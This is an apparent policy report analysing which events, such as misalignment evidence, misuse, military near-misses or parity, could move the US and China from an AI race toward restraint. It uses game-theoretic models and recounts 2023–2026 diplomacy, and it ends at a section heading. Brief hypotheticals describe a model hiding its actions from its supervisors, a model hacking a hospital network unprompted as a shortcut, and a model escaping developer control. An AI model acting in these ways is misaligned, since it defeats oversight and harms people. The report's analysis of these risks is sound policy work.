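# Events that could move the United States and China toward cooperation on AI

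## The AI rivalry and what counts as a trigger event

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence, and both governments treat the technology as a contest while also describing it as dangerous. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned in September 2026 that AI makes software weaknesses easier to find and exploit, while other Chinese leaders have called for faster development and technological self-reliance, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI, China closes the technology* (2026). President Donald Trump has said that the main thing in AI is beating China. Yet he and President Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) ("super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's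 term for advanced AI).

A dialogue commits neither the United States nor China to much. Restraint is any limit a state accepts on building, deploying or using AI that it would not accept if it were only competing. Each government has strong reasons to avoid restraint unless the other accepts it too, but some events might change those reasons for both at once.

### What the two countries compete for

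Much of the AI contest between the United States and China is over familiar goals, such as market share, advanced chips, better weapons, and influence over the countries that buy the technology. Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre distinguish five AI races between the two countries, according to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Holding back is hard because some people expect the winner to gain a decisive lead, an advantage in AI large enough to let one state impose its will on the other.

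Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose racing for such a prize, but in *Against racing to AGI* they reconstruct the reasoning of those who believe in it. On this view, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work, could take over most or all labour. Large groups of AGI systems would then speed up research and economic growth, and a state with a massive economic and technological advantage could turn it into military superiority. A decisive lead would be a finish line, which is why the word "race" fits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that nobody talks of a GDP race, because GDP growth has no finish line.

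American companies have led Chinese ones by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities. In early December 2026, a new Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, still scored 11 to 12 points below the top closed models on one widely used index, as reported in EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

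If one state slows down for safety and the other does not, the one that slows gives up the prize and may have to live with a rival that holds it. On the pro-racing view, each government most wants to race while the other holds back and least wants the reverse, so racing looks like the better move whatever the rival does (game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject that conclusion, partly because one state's actions influence whether the other races at all.

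The fear differs somewhat between the two capitals. Americans worry that China will catch up. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) want American companies to slow down together, and argue that today's gap matters less than the gap that would exist during a slowdown. Some of China's capability is homegrown. The rest comes from American sources through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), which could help Chinese companies catch up while American ones slowed down.

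For China, which is behind, a limit on both sides could make second place permanent. American restrictions already limit its access to advanced chips. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) expect Beijing to see any pressure on its open-source models, which users can download and modify, as a disguised attempt to hold back Chinese competitiveness.

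### Forms of restraint, from weakest to strongest

Restraint can mean anything from a sentence in a communiqué to a cap on the technology itself. Five forms cover most of the range:

1. A shared statement of principle. In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden both affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.
2. Exchange of safety practice. Government experts would show each other how they test a model for dangerous abilities, such as help with building a biological weapon, before its release.
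3. Warning of incidents. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents, the incident channel. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.
4. Limits on particular uses. Both states might promise, for example, never to let AI systems attack the other's power grid.
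5. Limits on development. Both might cap the computing power that a company may use to train a single model.

The 2024 statement barely meets the definition of restraint. As MacCarthy and Schonander describe it, each side already thought the policy wise for its own reasons, and neither made its commitment conditional on the other's. The two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Such statements come first because they require little sacrifice from either side. A cap on training would require both sides to give up something they want, and each would need to know that the other was doing the same.

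The upper end of the list is so hard to reach mainly because each side would struggle to verify that the other was keeping an agreement. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear programmes occupy a narrow niche and need facilities that outsiders can observe. Civilian and military AI are often the same thing, so inspectors checking a limit would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe would settle for making military systems recognisable, through distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks, with leading states and companies enforcing those standards together.

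People who favour talks disagree about how ambitious the talks should be. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo thinks the two governments could draw red lines around matters like AI-enabled cyber operations and autonomous military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander consider both goals premature. They would limit talks to exchanging safety practices and perhaps a commitment to get in touch when something urgent happens. Red lines would wait until gradual confidence-building has restored a minimum of trust. This approach is sensible for ordinary diplomacy, but it assumes there will be time to build trust gradually. It also leaves open whether a shock could move the two governments several steps toward cooperation at once.

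### Where the idea of a trigger comes from

A trigger event is a development that gives both governments reason to change their AI policies toward each other, whether they named it in advance or recognise it only afterwards. The idea comes from adaptive planning, a method for making policy for unpredictable conditions. It draws partly on Assumption-Based Planning, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, published in 1993.

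*Dynamic Adaptive Planning* (Walker, Marchau and Kwakkel, 2019) describes how this kind of planning works. Planners begin with a goal and an initial plan, then identify the plan's load-bearing assumptions, the ones whose failure would mean missing the goal. They protect the plan against some of these failures immediately. For the rest, they choose signposts, the facts to monitor, and triggers, the critical levels or events at which a prearranged response begins. They have to prepare these responses in advance by carrying out the studies, doing the design work, and lining up political and financial support, then keep the results on file until they need them.

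*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel, Walker and colleagues, 2013) used signposts of this kind in a long-term water plan for the Rhine Delta in the Netherlands. Robert Lempert of RAND describes a simpler example from climate policy. A legislature subsidises a clean technology, government agencies track its market share, and the subsidy ends once the figures show that the technology has succeeded or failed.

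The method needs some adapting to fit two rival states. A water authority chooses its own signposts and carries out its own response, but Washington and Beijing would have to interpret the same signpost in the same way, and each would have to believe that the other would act on it. Commitment is a problem even inside one country. Lempert notes that the climate study did not examine how today's legislature could make sure that later ones follow the plan.

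No list will include every important event. When unforeseen events undermine a plan's basic assumptions, adaptive planners start again from the beginning, which Walker et al. call reassessment. A trigger that governments recognise only afterwards would work this way, with no response prepared in advance.

### The four main candidates

For the AI rivalry, the most useful part of the method is its attention to load-bearing assumptions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four in the case for racing: that AGI is feasible soon, that a state that controls it while its competitors do not will gain a decisive lead, that national security depends on which state gains that lead, and that the other side is racing or soon will be. An event that invalidated one of these assumptions, or revealed a danger greater than losing the race, would give a government reason to reconsider racing.

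Shared evidence of dangerous misalignment would give both countries reason to doubt that the winner of the AI race will control what it has built. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims or uses methods that its developers did not intend and would reject.

Misuse means people deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. Its gravest form would be a mass-casualty attack, which could give both governments a common enemy.

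A near-miss in military AI is an incident that could have led to armed conflict or mass death but did not, such as an autonomous drone firing on the other side's ship and missing.

Parity means that neither side can expect to gain or keep a decisive lead in the race, which would remove the incentive to pursue one.

Misalignment and misuse are different problems, though they can do the same damage. A criminal who orders a model to break into a hospital's network is misusing it. A model that breaks in without being told to, as a shortcut to finishing some other job, is misaligned. Misuse gives governments a reason to control who has access to a model, while misalignment gives them a reason to question whether anyone should be running it.

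Parity depends on whether a lead could become decisive, so it does not require equal test scores. The two countries may be at parity already if a seven-month lead could never become decisive, but they are far from it if a few months would be enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that a state would need to be many steps ahead to gain a decisive advantage, and they doubt that any state could stay that far ahead while rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres.

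An attack or a military accident happens suddenly and commands attention. Officials must decide quickly what it means, often before they have the facts. Parity would develop over months or years without forcing a response on any particular day, so governments could miss it or prefer not to admit it. Choosing a threshold in advance is therefore far more important for gradual changes like this than for sudden events. Evidence of misalignment could come from one alarming episode or from test results that accumulate until they are hard to dismiss.

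### Whether an event justifies restraint, and whether it enables it

An event justifies restraint if it makes restraint the better choice, and enables restraint if it makes it politically and practically possible. Whether an event justifies restraint depends on what each state stands to gain or lose after taking the event into account. Whether it enables restraint depends on whether leaders can defend a limit at home, the other government believes the evidence, anyone can check compliance, and officials have a proposal ready.

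Suppose an American company discovers in private tests that its newest model hides its actions from the people supervising it, and that the cause is a training method Chinese companies also use. Slowing down might then be the better choice for both countries. But the proof is in confidential records and the model itself, which the company will not share with a rival. Beijing cannot check the claim and may well take it for a trick to make China slow down, so the discovery alone does not make restraint possible.

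A political opening can also exist without any change in what either country expects to gain from racing, for example when both leaders want something to announce at a summit. They would then probably issue a statement of principle rather than agree to a limit that requires them to give something up.

An event can also push the two sides further apart, sometimes while prompting them to talk. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in software, and that it would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point in the effort to restart talks between the two governments. But Anthropic also left Chinese institutions out of the group it formed to strengthen software against attacks, and its chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. In June the US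 government restricted foreign access to Mythos and to Claude Fable 5, a version with added safeguards, though it later lifted the controls on Fable.

The worst case is a preventive attack. James Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that even AGI would not let a state safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. Karl Mueller's reply, in effect, is that leaders act on what they believe. A government that thinks its rival is about to gain the ability to disarm it could strike out of fear, even if it is wrong. This matters particularly for evidence of misalignment. If an American model slipped out of its developers' control, Chinese leaders would also learn from the news how powerful American models have become, and they might respond to that by racing harder.

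## How to tell whether an event would make restraint rational

Whether restraint is the better choice for one government depends partly on what it expects the other to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on each other in this way, is one way to test whether an event would justify restraint. The simplest models treat the United States and China as players who each choose to race or hold back. Each outcome gives each player a payoff, a number for how good that outcome is for them. Nobody has measured these payoffs, but the models show which ones an event would have to change, and in which direction, to make restraint rational.

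### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Those who argue for racing treat the AI rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. In the usual story, police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, which makes betrayal a dominant strategy. Yet both do worse if both betray than if both stay silent. A promise to stay silent does not help, because each suspect would want to break it even if certain that the other would keep it.

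The stag hunt comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who expects the other to wait for the stag should wait too, since half a stag is better than a hare. A hunter who expects the other to chase a hare should do the same. The game therefore has two equilibria, combinations of choices in which neither hunter would gain by switching alone. Both hunters prefer the equilibrium in which they catch the stag, and they fail to reach it only if they doubt each other.

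Two rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma if each government would still race even if it were certain that the other would hold back. In that case, reassurance is useless until something changes the payoffs. If that certainty would lead each government to hold back too, the rivals are in a stag hunt, and reassurance may be all they need.

### A worked example

Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side and a mutual race is worth 0. A side that races alone gains 10, and the side left behind loses 5. If anyone races, a catastrophe costing each side 100 occurs with probability p, which takes 100p off both sides' expected payoffs. One government's payoffs are then:

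| | The other side holds back | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| This side holds back | 3 | −5 − 100p |
| This side races | 10 − 100p | −100p |

At p = 2%, racing alone is worth 8 and mutual restraint is worth 3, so even a government that fully trusted its rival to hold back would race. If the rival races, racing yields −2 and restraint −7. Racing is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does, and both sides end up with −2 instead of 3.

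A higher risk of catastrophe, p, makes racing alone less attractive and leaves the value of mutual restraint unchanged. The two options have equal value at p = 7%, and above that the game is a stag hunt. This threshold depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. If it lowered each side's payoff by 1,000, the threshold would be 0.7%.

Restraint is still a gamble above the threshold. At p = 10%, a government that holds back gets 3 if its rival does the same and −15 if the rival races. Racing yields 0 and −10. If q is the probability that the rival will hold back, restraint is the better choice when

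3q − 15(1 − q) > 0q − 10(1 − q),

which means when q is above 62.5%. A government that gives its rival only an even chance of holding back should race, although it believes that racing carries a one-in-ten risk of disaster.

When the other side is racing, the term 100p appears in both of the government's options, so it cancels out and racing is better by 5, whatever p is. Even at p = 50%, racing yields −50 and restraint yields −55. A government that is sure its rival will race therefore has no reason to let the size of the catastrophe affect its decision. The two main models of the AI race both contain this algebra but lead to very different conclusions.

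### When danger outweighs the first mover's advantage

RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents the more hopeful model. Each country chooses between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. They choose once, simultaneously, with the same information and the same view of the benefits and dangers. Exactly one country always reaches AGI first, and it receives a payoff of A. The other benefits later, as the technology spreads, and receives B.

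Two countries moving at the same pace have equal chances of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost, c, which covers risks such as misuse, loss of control over the AI and war between great powers. Accelerating against a rival that keeps to the baseline raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, so it pays only if

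(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

When this holds, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. When c is larger, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. It has the structure of a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable.

They summarise the result as cooperation becoming stable once the risks exceed the first mover's advantage. The formula sets a lower bar, because the danger has to outweigh only the value of the extra chance of winning from accelerating. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3, coming first is worth 8 more than coming second, but a shared loss above 1.6 is enough to make cooperation stable.

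In a second version of the model, the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, and collect the returns from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. If one country accelerates, the other can punish it by accelerating permanently. If the returns are better under mutual restraint than in a race, the threat of losing them can deter both countries from accelerating, especially when AGI is probably many rounds away. An event that convinced both governments that AGI was imminent would weaken that threat. A startling demonstration of what AI can do might therefore raise the perceived danger but also make cooperation harder to sustain.

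Abraham and colleagues recommend that the two countries build a shared assessment of the risks and ways to exchange information and verify each other's commitments. They put verification at the centre because, in every version of their game, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will want to accelerate too. They assume that both governments share an assessment of the risks from the start, but in reality a trigger event would have to produce it. The restraint they model is also fairly mild, since a country on the baseline path is still building AGI.

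### When the danger cancels out

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper last revised in May 2026, comes to almost the opposite conclusion. Two states are already racing, and the game ends when one of them, the leader, deploys AGI. The system is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. A safe system is worth V in total, and the follower receives a share S of it. An unsafe one costs each side D. The leader also pays an investment cost, I. The expected payoffs are:

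- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A state deploys as soon as leading is worth more than following. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether the state leads or follows, so it drops out of the comparison. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. In a winner-takes-all race, where S is zero, a state deploys once πV exceeds I.

Competition can trigger deployment long before deployment is worth the risk. Suppose the investment costs 1, the system is 90% likely to be safe, and each side would lose 100 in a catastrophe. Competition triggers deployment once AGI is worth about 1.1, but the leader does not break even, after counting its own expected losses from catastrophe, until AGI is worth about 12. Tan calls the range between those two values the "suicide region". If each side would lose 1,000 instead, the trigger would stay at about 1.1 and the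 break-even value would rise to about 112. A larger potential catastrophe therefore widens the range in which racing is self-destructive without slowing the race.

Tan argues that a state that refrains from striking first under nuclear deterrence can expect to survive, but a state that refrains from deploying AGI can't, because a rival's failed system would harm it as much as its own would. Tan describes two governments in a shorter version of the argument for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Both know the technology is unsafe, but they fear the other side getting it first even more.

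Tan seriously challenges the common expectation that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster, would frighten governments into cooperating. Such a disaster, Tan argues, would mainly raise the governments' estimate of D, which has no effect on when they deploy. It would matter only if it led them to change the payoffs in one of two ways.

One is to make the deployer liable. Before deploying, a developer would place a large sum in escrow or in a catastrophe bond, and forfeit it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if no harm followed. This cost falls only on the leader, so it does not cancel out. To align deployment with the two countries' joint interests, the liability would have to equal 2D, their combined damage. Tan acknowledges that no company or state could post that much against a global catastrophe, but argues that smaller sums would still delay deployment somewhat.

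The other way to make restraint rational is to share the prize, for example through a treaty that gives the loser part of the winner's gains. In the numerical case above, the follower's share would have to be about 48% before competition stopped causing premature deployment.

Both remedies are harder to apply between two great powers than between two companies. Washington and Beijing have no regulator above them to hold the deposit. A promise to share the prize is needed when one state gains a decisive lead, but it is also least believable then, because that state could refuse to share.

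### Why the two models disagree

The shared cost, c, also cancels in the RAND model, because it is on both sides of the inequality when Abraham and colleagues compare a country's options against a rival that accelerates. The two papers therefore give the same result for the right-hand column of the worked example, where the other side is racing. They differ on whether the left-hand column, where the other side holds back, is still possible.

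Tan attributes the difference to timing. The RAND model describes countries deciding whether to start racing, whereas Tan describes a race in which the opponent's acceleration is already the default. A follower in Tan's race can't end up in a world where nobody deploys, because following means that the rival has deployed.

However, a race rules out the left-hand column only if each government believes the other will carry on regardless. Tan's discussion of monitoring supports this reading. If reliable monitoring showed that a rival would be unable to deploy for a long time, Tan expects the leader to stop worrying about being overtaken and return to ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, in which D counts in full. This protection would end late in the race, when a lagging state that could see its rival nearing the finish might deploy an unsafe system first.

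The cancellation also relies on comparing leader and follower at the same moment, with the same chance of a safe system. If one state's decision to wait led the other to wait too, both would gain time for safety research. Suppose the extra time raised the chance of a safe system from 90% to 95%. With D at 100, each side's expected loss from catastrophe would fall from 10 to 5, so the losses would no longer cancel.

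Tan's conclusion therefore probably applies best to the last stage of a race, when each side thinks the other is about to deploy and neither can check. The RAND model fits better earlier, while both governments have time to observe and respond to each other, so a disaster that served as a warning would do more to encourage restraint if it came early.

A third model shows how much the result depends on what "holding back" means. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume that a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses to maximise safety has none. A pausing state can still win, but is less likely to. Pausing therefore reduces the danger even when the rival is racing, so the risk of catastrophe does not cancel out when a state compares racing with pausing.

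Depending on the payoffs, their two states are in one of four situations. In "preemption" both race, and in "safe harmony" each pauses whatever the other does. "Trust" is the stag hunt. In "subversion" the leading state pauses and the trailing one races to overtake it, which is the outcome American opponents of a pause fear most.

The thresholds are easiest to see in a winner-takes-all race between two evenly matched states with little technical uncertainty. Under their formulas, a mutual pause becomes stable once the catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Cutting the winner's advantage by 30% lowers that figure to about 0.8. For a state to pause while its rival races, the catastrophe has to be nearly nine times as bad as victory is good. This last result assumes the paused state keeps an 18% chance of winning, which seems closer to careful development than to a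 halt. If the state stopped completely, its chance would be close to zero and Tan's cancellation would apply again.

In some models, no event could change whether restraint is rational. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A state that slows down for safety while its rival continues therefore becomes less secure, and the result is a prisoner's dilemma. Because this measure of security has no term for catastrophe, no evidence of danger could change the outcome. The reasoning is that defeat by a rival is an immediate threat, while misalignment is a future one. An event that made misalignment look immediate would undermine that assumption, although the model's math would still hold.

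### How much trust restraint needs

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) think the rivals are already in a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They focus on artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental work. For the sake of argument, they accept the two assumptions behind the case for racing: that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and want above all to survive.

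They argue that those assumptions make the race itself a threat to survival. It could provoke a preventive attack. A system able to overpower the armies of great powers would be just as dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could dominate their own country, which in the United States could end liberal democracy.

Whether restraint is rational depends on how likely the rival is to build the technology, as well as on how dangerous it is. In one of their examples, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they do not. They consider a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, so they take the smaller risk and build it. If something persuaded them that the chance of China building it was only 5%, they would hold back, even if they feared losing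 control as much as before.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification can be far from perfect. They illustrate this with payoffs to each side of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for being left behind (the printed table swaps the figures for racing alone and being left behind). With these payoffs, a government needs only about 11% confidence that its rival will show restraint, because they assume that racing alone is worth much less than mutual restraint. In the worked example at p = 10%, where racing alone is less disastrous and being left behind is worse, it needs 62.5%. At p = 2%, no amount of confidence is enough. Their argument therefore applies to governments that already believe the race is very dangerous, and an event would have to create that belief where it is missing.

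A model may also need to give each country more than two options. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by RAND in June 2026, Philip Root models the United States and China as able to sabotage each other. Mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible, repeated play, and the option of a preemptive strike, and each of them makes the rivalry less stable. In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, repeated choices can support cooperation. Conditions for cooperation appear in Root's model only when he includes risks that accumulate over time and fall on both countries, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems. By cooperation, Root means nonproliferation, or keeping the technology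 out of other hands, which two rivals may accept more easily than limits on themselves.

An event that frightened both governments could lead to sabotage instead of restraint. A state that concludes its rival's project is intolerably dangerous has a reason to negotiate, but also a reason to break into the rival's data centres.

### What different events would change

The worked example can also represent events that change something other than the risk. The confidence a government needs depends on how much better mutual restraint is than racing alone (G) and how much worse being left behind is than a mutual race (L). If G is positive, restraint is the better choice when confidence exceeds L / (L + G).

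| Situation | Value of racing alone (mutual restraint = 3) | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| p = 2% | 8 | None is enough |
| p = 10% | 0 | 62.5% |
| p = 20% | −10 | 28% |
| p = 10%, loss from being left behind cut to 1 | 0 | 25% |
| p = 2%, prize cut to 4 | 2 | 83% |
| p = 2%, prize cut to 4 and loss cut to 1 | 2 | 50% |

Fast detection reduces the loss from being left behind, because a government that learns early of a rival's breakout can restart its own programme. Cutting that loss from 5 to 1 lowers the confidence needed at p = 10% from 62.5% to 25%. Doubling the perceived risk of catastrophe would have about the same effect, but fast detection works even if perceptions of the risk don't change.

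Detection can also deter cheating if a government that gets caught loses the prize. At p = 2%, a government that breaks an agreement gets 8 if nobody notices in time, and −2 if the other side responds and a mutual race follows. A 50% chance of timely detection lowers the expected payoff from cheating to 3, the same as keeping the agreement.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, reaches a similar result in a more detailed model of a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. With Gan's illustrative payoffs, a 32% chance of catching a secret advance in time is enough to deter it. The deterrent weakens during the pause because both countries keep adding computing power, which would let a follower that cheated catch up faster. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. After about 19 months, it would need less than seven, and adequate monitoring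 would cost more than either country gains from cooperating. An event could therefore justify an agreement that stops being worth keeping less than two years later, unless monitoring becomes cheaper or the countries find other ways to make the pause more valuable.

Parity shrinks the prize, so racing alone might be worth 4 instead of 10. Restraint then becomes possible at p = 2%, without any new evidence of danger. It remains fragile because mutual restraint is only slightly better than racing alone, and being left behind still means a loss of 5. Each government therefore needs to be 83% confident that the other will hold back. If parity also reduced the loss from being left behind, as it should when no lead can be decisive, the required confidence would fall to 50%. The example leaves out the possibility that closely matched rivals race harder for whatever advantage remains.

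If an event alarms only one government, both will still race. Suppose an incident convinces Washington that p is 10% while Beijing still believes it is 2%. Racing remains Beijing's dominant strategy. Washington can work this out, so it compares −15 for holding back with −10 for racing, and races. Both governments also race if each privately believes that p is 10% but thinks the other believes it is 2%. Restraint becomes rational only if each government accepts the evidence and knows that the other has accepted it too.

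Fear can speed up the race if each government trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. In Tan's model, a state that considers its own system safer places extra value on deploying first, equal to D multiplied by the difference between the two systems' chances of being safe. If American leaders think an American AGI would be 90% likely to be safe and a Chinese one 80%, and D is 100, this "saviour premium" adds 10 to the value of winning. The premium grows with D, so the people most worried about catastrophe have the strongest motive to race. By the same formula, a state that came to think its own systems were less safe would have a reason to wait. The effect of an accident on the race therefore depends on whether each government blames the other side's carelessness or a weakness that both sides' systems share.

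### A checklist for judging an event

In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis used the prisoner's dilemma to explain when rival states are most likely to cooperate. Cooperation is more likely when each side would gain little by exploiting the other and lose little by being exploited, when both would gain a lot from cooperating and lose a lot if neither does, and when each expects the other to cooperate. Applied to AI, these conditions suggest four questions about any event.

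1. **Does it change the prize?** Look for reasons to doubt that the winner could gain or keep a decisive lead, or for a credible way to share the gains. In the worked example, racing alone has to become worth less than mutual restraint.
2. **Does it change the perceived risk of racing?** The danger must be one that restraint would reduce. If a catastrophe were just as likely after both sides held back, for instance because the dangerous model was already free to download, 100p would be in all four cells of the table and would cancel everywhere.
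3. **Does it change both sides' beliefs?** Each government has to accept the evidence and know that the other accepts it. An event that each side explains by the other's incompetence may make both race faster.
4. **Does it change the cost of being cheated?** Ask how soon a government would notice that its rival had resumed racing, and whether it could still catch up. A shorter delay lets a government hold back with less trust in its rival.

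## What has brought the two governments to talk so far

The US and Chinese governments have talked about AI on and off since November 2023. They have never agreed to cap or slow its development, so the talks are weak evidence about what would produce serious restraint, but better evidence about what brings two rivals to talk at all.

### Woodside and Geneva, 2023–2024

On 15 November 2023, at a summit near San Francisco, Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI. The two governments were trying to repair relations after a bad year, in which the US Air Force shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, and AI was a new subject that neither would lose much by discussing. No AI accident or attack had prompted the agreement. ChatGPT had made AI famous a year earlier, and two weeks before the summit both countries had signed a declaration on AI risk at Bletchley Park in Britain.

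The two governments held their first formal AI talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement and agreed on no projects or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In separate summaries of the meeting, both governments called the talks constructive and said they wanted to continue them.

The two delegations came for different reasons. The Foreign Ministry department that handles North America led China's delegation, supported by the agencies for science, planning, the internet and industry. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which included officials specialising in AI safety and critical technologies. The Americans wanted a channel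 for managing specific risks.

Each side also brought a complaint that the other was unlikely to resolve. The Americans objected to misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on chips and other pressure on their AI industry. China also wanted the United Nations to have the central role in setting global rules, which the United States did not endorse.

The two governments later agreed to a second round but did not hold it before Biden left office. Biden and Xi did make their statement on nuclear weapons at their last meeting, in Lima in November 2024. After Trump returned to office, his administration showed little interest in restarting safety talks, and AI negotiations centred on chip exports and access to computing power.

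The Geneva talks are a useful baseline for judging later events. The leaders of both countries had endorsed the talks, but no event had changed what either government expected to gain from racing, so the talks produced only one meeting.

### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first American president to do so in nine years. On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, announced that the two leaders had agreed to a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The general reason he gave was that China and the United States, as the two leading AI powers, needed to work together on developing and governing the technology.

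The White House had made no formal announcement by then, but Trump and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already discussed the subject on television. Trump told Fox News that guardrails were hard to propose "when we are competing with each other", but added that he wanted some. Bessent was more definite on CNBC, where he said the "two A.I. superpowers" would work out a protocol for best practice to make sure that "non-state actors don't get ahold of these models".

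The summit took place amid several disputes. Before it, a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). The State Department also sanctioned three Chinese firms for supplying satellite imagery that helped Iran attack American forces.

Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, for the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations. They also held what China's Commerce Ministry called the first AI dialogue under that mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Tariff negotiators handled this dialogue, whereas diplomats and security officials had handled the talks in Geneva.

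The incident channel seems to have begun as an American proposal. After the New York talks, Bessent said the United States had suggested a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

Trump's public position that week was much less cooperative. He told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of his meeting with Xi, 24 September, he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", and that China did too. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, meaning the Department of Justice. Hours later Xi said, standing next to him, that the two countries had the capability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. But both leaders had rebuffed calls from the American technology industry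 to slow development, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026), an Al Jazeera report.

### One agreement in two texts

Late on 25 September the White House published its account of the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese version, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), followed the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages of both governments, which differ in a few places:

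| | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | Exchanging views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchanging views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
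| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

The two passages are the same in substance. Both governments refer to the "next" exchange, which suggests that they counted the New York talks as the first. Neither passage defines an incident, names an event that led to the agreement, or commits either country to any limits.

The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", as Berkowitz reports, but China's eight items don't include this agreement. The Chinese Foreign Ministry told reporters that it respected Trump's choice of term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), but it continued to write "AI" in its own text. The difference is harmless as long as both terms cover the same systems. But most researchers use "super intelligence" only for AI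 far beyond human ability, so the term could cause trouble if one government later argued that an ordinary model's failure was not a "super intelligence" incident.

China listed the AI agreement seventh, between cooperation against drug trafficking and the lease of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. Below the list, it said that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. This memorandum is separate from the incident channel.

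### Bessent's agenda and the Shenzhen meeting

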